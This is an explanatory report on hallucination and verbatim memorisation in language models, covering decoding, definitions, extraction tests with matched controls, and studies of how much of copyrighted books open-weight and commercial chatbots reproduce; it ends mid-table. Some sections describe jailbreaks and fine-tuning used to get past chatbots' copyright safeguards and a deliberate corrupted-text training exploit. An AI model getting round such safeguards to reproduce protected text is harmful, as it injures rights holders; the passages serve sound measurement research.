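# Hallucination and verbatim copying in neural text generation: causes, measures and remedies

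## How a language model writes, and what counts as copying or inventing

Neural text generation is the production of prose, code or other text by a neural network, now almost always a large language model. Such a model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that developers have fitted to a very large collection of text. People use these models to draft letters, summarise medical consultations, answer questions and write software. The output is usually fluent, which can hide two failures. A model sometimes reproduces a passage of its training text word for word. It also sometimes produces statements that are false or that the supplied material does not support, which researchers call hallucinations.

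Copying and invention both cause problems outside the laboratory. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, count more than one hundred pending lawsuits over generative AI and copyright, a growing number of which concern outputs that match or resemble a protected work. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, cites an investigation that found at least one hallucinated reference in each of nearly 300 papers accepted at the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025. The same procedure produces both failures, although copying looks like too much fidelity to existing text and invention like too little.

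### From training text to the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) represents this as a function that maps a sequence *p* to a distribution P(· | *p*) over the next token. To produce a text, a program picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

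The probabilities come from training. Developers assemble a corpus, typically of web pages, books, academic publications, technical blogs and online discussions. Pretraining runs the model over this corpus and adjusts its weights to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. The objective measures how well the model predicts the corpus and has no separate term for truth or originality.

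Pretraining produces a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers then turn it into a chatbot, usually by fine-tuning it on example requests and responses and then applying reinforcement learning, which shifts the weights towards responses that score well with human raters or an automatic judge. The model keeps some of what it learned earlier. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports work on code generation in which text memorised during fine-tuning mostly survived reinforcement learning.

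### Decoding

Decoding is the rule for choosing the next token from the model's probabilities. Suppose the text so far is "The committee will meet on". The second column below shows illustrative probabilities for the next token, and the other columns show the chance of choosing each token under three common rules.

| Next token | Model's probability | Greedy | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
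| Monday | 30% | 100% | 55% | 33% |
| Tuesday | 25% | 0 | 45% | 28% |
| Thursday | 20% | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| Friday | 15% | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Wednesday | 6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same text. In long texts, it sometimes repeats the same sentence over and over. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most likely tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100% and draws one at random. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold *p*, and draws from that set. The set is smaller when a few tokens hold most of the probability. For example, if "bag" has a 97% probability after "The cat's out of the", nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 keeps only "bag", while top-k sampling with *k* = 2 also keeps a much less likely token. Lowering the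 temperature shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly.

Although nobody in this example has told the model when the committee meets, all three rules produce a day. Greedy decoding produces Monday every time, but that consistency is not evidence that the committee meets on Monday.

Long exact copies are also informative because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which shrinks fast as the passage gets longer. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) point out that if every token has a probability of 90%, a model will produce a 50-token passage in full only about 0.5% of the time, and a 100-token passage about 0.0027% of the time. They also tested one of Meta's early LLaMA models, which was trained on *The Great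 Gatsby*. Under top-k sampling with *k* = 40, it gave a 50-token continuation of a quotation from the novel a probability of about 35%, which is higher than ordinary skill at predicting English would produce.

### What counts as copying

Memorisation is the encoding of a particular training text in a model, so that the model gives that text unusually high probability. Extraction is getting the model to output a memorised text. Lemley and Cooper distinguish the two because memorisation is a property of the trained model, whereas extraction happens in its outputs and is evidence of memorisation. A model may have memorised a passage that no user ever extracts, perhaps because nobody supplies the right opening words. They also warn that "memorisation" is technical shorthand, and that it is misleading to compare it to a student learning for an exam.

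Researchers define memorisation in several ways, which Xiong and colleagues compare. A common test splits a training text into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix and checks whether it reproduces the suffix exactly. Looser definitions allow edits up to a threshold, and text that matches except for a small, stated number of changed tokens is called near-verbatim. Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained with the text to models trained without it, and counts the text as memorised only if the first group predicts it much better. This definition is the cleanest but takes the most compute, because it requires training more models.

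Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *FictionalQA*, distinguish verbatim memorisation from factual memorisation, in which a model can use a fact from its training text without repeating the wording. In their example, a model may correctly answer why cats see so well in the dark after training on nothing more than an encyclopaedia-style article about cats' eyes. Users nearly always want models to use facts this way, and this report does not count it as copying.

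A model can also repeat text from its prompt rather than from its training corpus. A user who asks for an essay on a famous quotation expects the essay to include it, and a lawyer who pastes in a contract wants its clauses back unaltered. When Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024) measured how much chatbot output already existed online, in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, they discounted whatever each matching string shared with the prompt, because a test that omits this step counts correct quotation as copying.

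Common wording is harder to deal with. Aerni and colleagues counted matches of at least 50 characters and found both rare strings and everyday idioms among them. With a minimum of 30 characters, almost every text had a match, whether a person or a model had written it. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) lists strings that a model completes without error, including a series of numbered variable names, a well-known verse from the Book of Acts and a run of consecutive calendar dates, which anyone could continue. A copyright line from a common software licence scores nearly as high.

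Tiwari and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show why a high probability alone cannot settle the matter. For a prefix *p* and a suffix *s*,

P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*) × P(*p* | *s*) / P(*p*).

The left side can be large because *s* is common everywhere, which makes P(*s*) large, or because *s* is tied to this one prefix, which makes the ratio large. A model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" may only be reproducing a popular placeholder name, even if that exact sentence is in the corpus. The test of Tiwari and colleagues therefore accepts a suffix as memorised only if it is much more likely after its own prefix than after prefixes drawn at random from the training data. For the largest models they tried from two of Meta's families, OPT and LLaMA, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier criteria had labelled memorised failed this test. The share depends on the thresholds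 chosen, so it is better read as a warning about simple matching than as a fixed rate. Researchers still disagree about the boundary. Kirchenbauer and colleagues count "the cat's out of the bag" as verbatim memorisation, while Tiwari and colleagues designed their test to exclude such strings.

### What counts as inventing

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), by Ziwei Ji and colleagues, is the usual starting point. It defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. This definition suits translation and summarisation, where there is always a source. Chatbots often answer without one, so the term now also covers fluent generated content that is false, as well as content that is not supported by the source it should be based on.

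That sense combines two standards, factuality (agreement with the world) and faithfulness (agreement with the supplied source). Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give an example in which the two conflict. A prompt states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call the reply a hallucination because it departs from the source, while a researcher in open question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation state what it treats as the true world, how much of that world the model can access, and which source takes precedence when two conflict.

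Unfaithful content comes in two kinds. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as when an article reports that a company missed analysts' expectations and the summary says it exceeded them. Extrinsic hallucinations add something the source does not mention, which may be true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found an example in summaries of a news article about the race for London mayor. One system correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. The journalist's own summary included the same date. Under a strict test of faithfulness, "2016" is an error, even though it would pass a test of factuality. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when true, but over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their study were wrong. Those systems are old, so the rate is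 weak evidence about current ones. The strict test is still the safer choice for a summary of a patient's record, because a reader will assume every line comes from the record.

Researchers do not all use these terms in the same way. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calls content extrinsic when it is inconsistent with the model's training data, and treats factuality as a separate problem. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but is a hallucination only in the broad sense. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses the same distinction to choose its test sets, so anyone comparing two published hallucination rates has to check which definition each one uses.

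Hallucination is hard to define even for a small, closed task. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) applied three published error schemes to the same sentences about a cheap Italian restaurant. The labels disagreed, and each scheme grouped together errors that carry different risks. One scheme, for instance, could not separate "a veggie restaurant", which the input leaves open, from "an affordable Norwegian restaurant", which contradicts it. Van Deemter sees a deeper difficulty in open-ended tasks such as essay writing, where it is hard to say what input the text is supposed to express.

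A yes-or-no label has other gaps. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, describes a basketball report that credits one player with leading the Grizzlies and then says that Isaiah Thomas scored 15 points. The score is correct, but Thomas played for the opposing team. Reiter would count any statement that leads the reader to a false belief, even if it is literally true, and would also weight errors by the harm they do. Wrongly writing that a patient was vomiting can change the treatment, while the same mistake about the patient's wife probably will not. A system that makes more errors overall may therefore be better if its errors do less harm.

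Any table of results needs a separate column for abstention, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know, because abstention warns the reader, unlike a confident error. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

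### One request, three outputs

A request for a reference shows how close copying and inventing are. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no search tool, for recent papers on several computer-science topics, with each paper's authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages.

When asked for a paper on vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, the model cited the 2021 paper that introduced the Swin Transformer and got all eight authors, the conference and the page range right. This is an exact copy of a real record, which is what the user wanted. Copying a page of a recent novel in the same way could be grounds for a lawsuit.

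Another output credited Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in *Communications of the ACM*, 2023. They did publish an article in that journal, but it was called "Generative adversarial networks" and appeared in 2020. The first half of the output's title is the title of their 2014 conference paper, and the second half reads like a survey by someone else. The volume and pages are also wrong. This blended reference would pass a careless check, because a search for the authors and the journal finds the real article.

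The model also cited "Self-Attention for Raw Numerical Tabular Data", by Kossen and three co-authors, in a real engineering journal. Niimi found no such paper. It is entirely invented, though its record is formatted as neatly as the Swin record.

No surface feature distinguishes the three, so a checker has to compare each field with an outside catalogue. The prompt also affected the result. Under its instructions, the model could leave doubtful fields blank but could not add any explanation, and Niimi notes that this in effect ruled out "I don't know" as a reply.

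### The order of work

Anyone who builds or judges a text generator should test it before trying to repair it, and should decide beforehand what counts as a failure, which reference source to use and how to treat abstentions. They should then find the cause, a step people often skip. Of the 91 papers that Kim and colleagues audited, 15% concluded that the model needed external knowledge, and most of those (11% of the 91) had never checked whether rewording the question or changing the decoding would correct the answer. The remedy should fit the cause. Bang and colleagues observe that abstention prevents invented content but adds no knowledge, while supplying documents can add it. After applying the remedy, they should repeat the original test and also test for the other failure, since a generator held closely to its sources may copy more of their wording.

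## Testing whether a model has memorised a given text

To test for memorisation, the tester chooses texts, splits each into a prefix and a suffix, prompts the model with the prefix, and scores the output against the suffix. The tester then repeats the test on similar texts that the model never saw. Many published studies leave out this comparison, and without it a match may only show that the suffix was easy to predict. The choices made at each step can change the result severalfold, so an extraction rate means little unless the study reports those choices.

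### Choosing and splitting the texts

To estimate how much of a collection such as Wikipedia a model has memorised, the tester can score a random sample of passages. For a single work such as a novel, the tester can score every passage, using overlapping windows so that no sentence is missed because of where a window begins. Models with public training data, such as the OLMo 2 family, are the easiest to test because anyone can check whether a text was in the corpus.

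Test results also depend on the kind of text. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) gave a small OLMo 2 model the first 25 tokens of documents from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 25. Many of the documents it continued correctly were software licences and other boilerplate. A memorisation rate measured on a random web sample may therefore be a poor guide to memorisation of novels or private emails.

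Researchers usually take 100 tokens and use the first 50 as the prefix and the last 50 as the suffix. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes a 50-token match, about 37 English words, as the field's minimum for claiming extraction. Shorter suffixes produce more matches, but more of them are common phrases. Longer suffixes make each match stronger evidence of memorisation, but a single changed token prevents an exact match.

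Xiong and colleagues report that longer prefixes make exact completion more likely, because they leave less doubt about which text the model should continue. Long prefixes are therefore useful for finding as much memorised text as possible, while short ones are closer to what a user might type by chance.

### Prompting the model

With a completion model, the prompt can be just the prefix. Chatbots are harder to test because their later training teaches them to answer a user rather than continue a document. Testers can overcome this by using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions, or by fine-tuning the model on other text. Both methods can bring out memorised passages that a plain prefix does not. They also make it easier to include part of the answer in the prompt, which is a reason to run the same prompts on texts the model has not seen.

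### Three ways to score the output

Greedy extraction is the most common score. It succeeds only if the model's greedy continuation is identical to the suffix. If *p* is the prefix, *s* the suffix and *g*(*p*) that continuation, then

greedy score = 1 if *g*(*p*) = *s*, and 0 otherwise.

This is cheap and repeatable, but it examines only one of the many continuations that a user might receive.

Probabilistic extraction measures how likely the model is to produce the exact suffix under a decoding rule that involves chance, typically top-k sampling with *k* = 40. For a 50-token suffix, the probability is the product

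P(*s* | *p*) = P(*s*₁ | *p*) × P(*s*₂ | *p*, *s*₁) × … × P(*s*₅₀ | *p*, *s*₁, …, *s*₄₉).

The usual threshold for success is P(*s* | *p*) ≥ 0.001. The tester can calculate this probability without generating any text, by running the model once over the true text and multiplying the probabilities of the suffix tokens, each given the true tokens before it. A tester without access to the model's probabilities has to sample instead, and the chance of seeing the suffix at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − P(*s* | *p*))ⁿ. At the threshold of 0.001, it takes about 3,000 attempts for this chance to reach 95%.

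Near-verbatim extraction also counts small departures from the suffix. The tester chooses an edit distance and a tolerance ε, and adds up the probabilities of all suffixes *v* within that tolerance:

P_ε(*s* | *p*) = Σ P(*v* | *p*), over all *v* with distance(*v*, *s*) ≤ ε.

The threshold is again 0.001. Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two suffixes have different tokens. Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one suffix into the other, so an extra token near the beginning counts as one edit instead of misaligning every later position. An exact match is simpler to explain and defend, but a near-verbatim match is closer to what a reader would recognise as a copy, provided that the tester keeps the tolerance small and states it.

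The choice of decoding method can determine whether a test detects memorisation. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) gave the first 50 tokens of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* to the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first LLaMA model. The greedy continuation differed slightly from the novel, so greedy extraction with exact matching failed. Under top-k sampling, however, the exact suffix had a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in seven attempts. The average probability per token was about 96%.

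The greedy continuation was a near-verbatim copy with a probability of 0.1477, and a third version had a probability of 0.0671. The three versions have a combined probability of 0.1477 + 0.1431 + 0.0671 = 0.3579. This is a lower bound on the near-verbatim score because other close variants exist. The same passage therefore scores zero, 14% or at least 36%, depending on the definition.

Exact matching misses some passages entirely. In the largest Llama 2 model, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues found 1,606 sequences from the same novel that reached the threshold only when near-verbatim copies were included. For 1,289 of these, the exact suffix had a probability of zero because at least one of its tokens was not among the 40 most likely. Many of the differences were trivial, such as a space after a dash.

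### Finding the near-verbatim copies

The near-verbatim score is hard to calculate. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion suffixes lie within two substitutions of a 50-token target, which is too many to score. Nearly all of them are nonsense with almost no probability.

A tester could instead sample many continuations and count how many fall within the tolerance, but this takes many samples when the probability is low. If the true value is 0.01, about 300 samples are needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit, and one hit gives only a rough idea of the rate. At the threshold of 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples, which would produce around 100 hits. The tester would have to repeat this for thousands of other passages.

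Cooper, Lemley and colleagues use beam search instead. Greedy decoding follows one partial text, whereas beam search follows several and keeps the most probable ones. Their version obeys the top-k rule, so that the probabilities match those of ordinary sampling. With a beam of 20 and *k* = 40, it works as follows:

1. Start from the prefix and calculate the probabilities of the 40 likeliest next tokens, rescaled to add up to 100%.
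2. Extend every partial text in the beam by each of its 40 tokens, which gives up to 800 candidates, and multiply each candidate's probability so far by that of its new token.
3. Keep the 20 most probable candidates and discard the rest.
4. Repeat until the continuations are 50 tokens long, but keep all 800 candidates from the last step.
5. Discard the continuations that differ from the true suffix by more than the tolerance, and add up the probabilities of the others.

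The sum never exceeds the true near-verbatim probability, because it adds the exact probabilities of only some of the qualifying suffixes. The search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For the *Gatsby* passage above, the total was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact suffix.

A search this narrow works because memorised text leaves the model few likely alternatives. To reach a total probability of 0.001 over 50 tokens, a continuation must average about 87% per token (geometric mean) and can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times. Such a continuation is likely to stay among the best 20 at each step. The search can still discard a qualifying copy early on, so a low result does not rule out a higher true value.

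A variant of the method also discards any partial text that can no longer finish within the tolerance. This leaves more room in the beam for close copies and lets the search stop early when no such text remains.

The gain is clearest across a large sample. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on sequences from 10,000 Wikipedia articles in its training data, with a tolerance of five token edits. The share of sequences that met each definition was:

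| Scoring method | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic, by beam search | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Counting near-verbatim copies raises the probabilistic rate from 1.42% to 2.57%, and the most inclusive method finds about four times as many sequences as the strictest. Rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 sequences from articles written after the model's training data ended, so the extra matches were not just text the model could predict without having memorised it.

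### Comparing with texts the model never saw

A capable model can correctly predict some text it has never seen, and it does so more often when the suffix is shorter. A matched comparison corrects for this by running the same test on similar unseen texts to measure how often prediction alone produces a match. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formal test.

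The tester collects *N* unseen texts, called controls, which should resemble the text under test in source, format and length. The model, prompts, decoding rule and scoring must also be the same for both. The p-value for a candidate text is

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1).

Suppose a tester has 19 controls and a candidate with a score of 0.02. If every control scores lower, the p-value is (1 + 0)/20 = 5%. If two controls score 0.02 or more, it is (1 + 2)/20 = 15%, and the candidate's score is no longer unusual. The tester chooses an acceptable false-positive rate in advance and claims memorisation only if the p-value is no higher than that rate.

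This is a conformal test, which uses the rank of a score and makes no assumption about how scores are distributed. If the candidate were also unseen and came from the same source as the controls, it would be equally likely to take any rank among the *N* + 1 scores. The number of controls therefore limits how strong a claim can be. With 19 controls, the candidate would have a one in 20 chance of ranking first, so the test cannot support a false-positive rate below 5%. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the candidate has to score higher than the fifth-highest control.

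The guarantee covers one candidate at a time. A tester who applied the 0.1% threshold to 5,000 unseen texts should expect about five false claims, so a list of passages flagged as memorised needs a correction for multiple tests.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after its training data ended. All the prefixes were 50 tokens long. Greedy decoding with exact matching gave these results:

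| Suffix length | Training suffixes reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

The floor is the false-positive rate that can be established from the controls. At 10 tokens, it is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate, so roughly a quarter of the hits were false positives. All the training passages were in the corpus, and the test cannot identify which hits came from prediction rather than memorisation. Someone who tested only training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54% to memorisation.

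The 50-token floor is based on a single match among the controls, and that control contained older text that the model had probably seen. The true false-positive rate at that length is therefore likely below 5%.

Longer suffixes also give better results when the score is a probability. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues could claim memorisation for 2.64% of passages with 50-token suffixes and 1.06% with 10-token suffixes, even though the shorter suffixes produced far more raw matches. The usual threshold of 0.001 is higher than necessary for 50-token suffixes from Wikipedia and far too low for 10-token ones.

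If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold will be too low and the tester will overestimate memorisation. Controls that contain training text lead to an underestimate, and a recent publication date is not enough to rule this out. In the Wikipedia experiment, 12 of the 5,000 recent passages reused older material. Removing them raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06% at the strictest setting.

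Random sampling does not suit a single book, because neighbouring passages overlap and resemble one another. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues instead pair the book with a later one by the same author, remove any quotations from older works, and use the highest remaining score in the later book as the threshold. For *The Hunger Games*, the control was *Sunrise on the Reaping*, from which they removed lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". This method shows how high the model scores similar prose that it was not trained on, but it gives no certified false-positive rate.

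### Prompts that contain the answer

Repeating text supplied in the prompt is not evidence that a chatbot has memorised it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked OLMo 2's chat version to repeat, word for word, 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 unseen ones. It reproduced 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones. Without the unseen passages for comparison, the 70.1% might be mistaken for a very high extraction rate.

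Less obvious versions of this problem occur in published research. One method searches for a string of tokens that makes a model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the string is shorter than the sentence. When Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used an adapted version on Llama 2 13B, it succeeded with a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. The model may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but success with this method is not evidence that it did.

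In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Xinyue Liu and colleagues report that fine-tuned commercial models can reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. They prompted each model with detailed plot summaries of short excerpts, generated 100 outputs for each excerpt, and counted every run of five or more words that appeared anywhere in the book. Cooper objects that five words are far too few to show memorisation, particularly when the outputs total about 100 times the book's length. The summaries also contain names, events and some of the book's original phrases. Liu and colleagues discarded five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could still assemble a match from shorter phrases in it.

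Cooper, who has published competing measures, accepts that the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction, but objects to the coverage figure of 85–90%. Because the study did not run the same procedure on unseen books, nobody can tell how much of that coverage is memorisation.

### Can a model complete a text it never saw?

Some researchers doubt that even a long exact match shows that a text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters from scratch and collected the 50-token sequences whose second half each model could complete from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models on what was left. The new models still completed up to 40%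 of the deleted sequences.

Stricter deletion reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues deleted every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target, which removed about 31% of the training data. The new model still completed about 1% of the targets, most of which were simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

They also showed that someone could exploit this. They took recent texts that the models could not have seen, made up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each, and fine-tuned models on those versions alone. In some versions they replaced every second token with a random one, and in others they switched letters between upper and lower case. The models could often produce the original text afterwards, and even a model with half a billion parameters could do so when trained on the versions with replaced tokens. A developer could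 therefore truthfully report that a text shares no long string with the training data, even though the model can recite it.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that a model that has read a nearly identical copy of a deleted sequence has, for practical purposes, read the sequence itself, so completing it is evidence of memorisation. Findings by Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues support this argument. They took a random sample of the sequences that a model could still complete after exact copies were deleted, and found near-duplicates of every one in the training data. Many of the sequences that could still be completed came from web templates, such as pages that give the same history for different surnames. They found no case in which a model had composed a long, distinctive passage independently.

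The reply is less complete for the corrupted texts. A version with half its tokens replaced is not a near-duplicate under a tolerance of five edits, yet a model trained on many such versions recovered the original. The information was still in the training data, but it would not count under a definition that compares one passage at a time. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues constructed these versions deliberately and did not achieve the same effect with natural text.

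The two sides therefore disagree less about what models do than about what it means for a text to be in the training data. A long match that passes a matched comparison is good evidence that the model learned from the text or from close copies of it, but it does not show which file or website the text came from. Because other copies may remain, deleting one file may not stop a model from reproducing its contents.

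### What a failed extraction does not show

If a text does not pass the test, the tester cannot say whether the model has memorised it, because the test limits how often a tester wrongly claims memorisation but not how often memorised text goes undetected. A different prefix or decoding rule might extract it, as the *Gatsby* passage shows. Cooper describes an experiment in which Javier Rando fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and obtained pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned in earlier training.

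A failed test does not show that the text was missing from the training data. Joseph Finder's novel *Killer Instinct* was in the data for Llama 3.1, but when Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested every part of it on the 70-billion-parameter model, only one 50-token window scored above the threshold.

A model can also memorise a text that users have no realistic chance of seeing. The probability thresholds for books in that study were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, because the model almost never gives unseen prose a higher probability. At a probability of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of one exact copy would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand per second would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that the model would almost certainly produce within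 a stated number of attempts. By exact matching, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* passed the comparison, but only 12.3% both passed it and was almost certain to appear within 100,000 attempts.

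## How much copying has been found in books and in everyday output

Researchers measure copying in two ways. Some give a model the opening of a known text and measure how much of the rest it can reproduce. Others give it ordinary requests and check how much existing text appears in the answers. A model can score high on the first test and low on the second, because it may have memorised a lot of text that it rarely reproduces in response to ordinary requests.

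### Books that open-weight models can reproduce

Books3 is a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers, including Meta, used as training data. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 of these books. They drew 100 at random and chose the other 100, which included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

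They used probabilistic extraction with the usual 50-token prefixes and suffixes, and started a new window every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 windows for *The Great Gatsby* alone. They then worked out each book's coverage, which is the share of its characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a threshold τ:

coverage(τ) = characters inside a suffix with P(*s* | *p*) ≥ τ / all characters in the book.

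The table gives coverage for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the authors suing Meta. All three models had both books in their training data.

| Model | Book | τ = 1% | τ = 10% | τ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Harry Potter | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sandman Slim | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | Harry Potter | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
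| Llama 1 65B | Sandman Slim | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | Harry Potter | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | Sandman Slim | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

At the usual threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the Harry Potter novel was about 96%. For most of the 200 books, coverage was below 2% even in this model, much closer to the figure for *Sandman Slim*. Coverage of the same book also varied between models of similar size. For *The Alchemist*, it was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B, 6% in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model. Among Meta's own models, newer versions usually memorised more than older ones of the same size.

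An average over the whole collection hides this variation. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of sequences drawn at random from Books3, but it had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Only the second figure would help Orwell's publisher. Cooper and colleagues argue that class actions are a poor fit for claims about memorisation, because memorisation has to be assessed separately for each book and each model.

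Coverage also depends on how much text the tester supplies. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, it rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. Longer prefixes did not raise coverage in this way for books the model had never seen. On novels published in 2025, the Llama models scored above the threshold only for copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft's Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages of a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but these were widely quoted texts such as verses from the King James Bible.

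The tester supplies the true text before every passage, so high coverage does not necessarily mean that a model can write out a book from start to finish. Cooper and colleagues tested this separately with Llama 3.1 70B and Harry Potter. They supplied the first few words of the novel and, later, the chapter numbers, and otherwise the model continued from its own output. It produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most differences were in spacing, capitals and marks for italics. They chose this pairing because the earlier scores were so high, and they say that most books would not give such a result.

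### Books that commercial chatbots can reproduce

Unlike open-weight completion models, commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found in *Extracting books from production language models* that these safeguards did not fully prevent such copying. In August and September 2025, they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the United States. They chose mostly books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, so their results do not estimate how much of an average book these chatbots would reproduce.

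Their outputs were often tens of thousands of words long and departed from the book in places, so neither an exact match nor a small edit distance would have been a useful test. They used near-verbatim recall, which is the share of the book's words that the output reproduces in long matching blocks and in the right order. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output have in common, then repeat the search in the text on either side of it.
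2. Join neighbouring runs if the gap between them is at most two words in both texts, and discard any block with fewer than 20 matching words.
3. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, and discard any with fewer than 100 matching words.
4. Add up the matching words in the blocks that are left and divide by the number of words in the book.

Both joining steps also require the gap to be about the same length in the two texts. Suppose an output matches 60 words of a novel, changes one word and then matches 50 more. The two runs join into one block, which counts as 110 words because the changed word is left out. If the gap were 15 words long, the runs would stay separate, and both would be discarded because each has fewer than 100 words.

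Ahmed and colleagues exclude short matches because a long text about the same characters will share names and ordinary phrases with the novel by chance. When GPT-4.1 continued the opening of *A Game of Thrones*, it described a pale shape among the trees and a tall, gaunt figure stepping out, as the novel does, but mostly in different words, and its recall for that book was zero. The rule also discards some real copying, such as passages that appear in the wrong order, which they accept because they would rather undercount than overcount.

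Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most other runs reproduced 10% or less. All four chatbots failed at the first step on *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, and on a novel published in July 2025 that served as the unseen control.

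The longest single block, in words, varied just as widely:

| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
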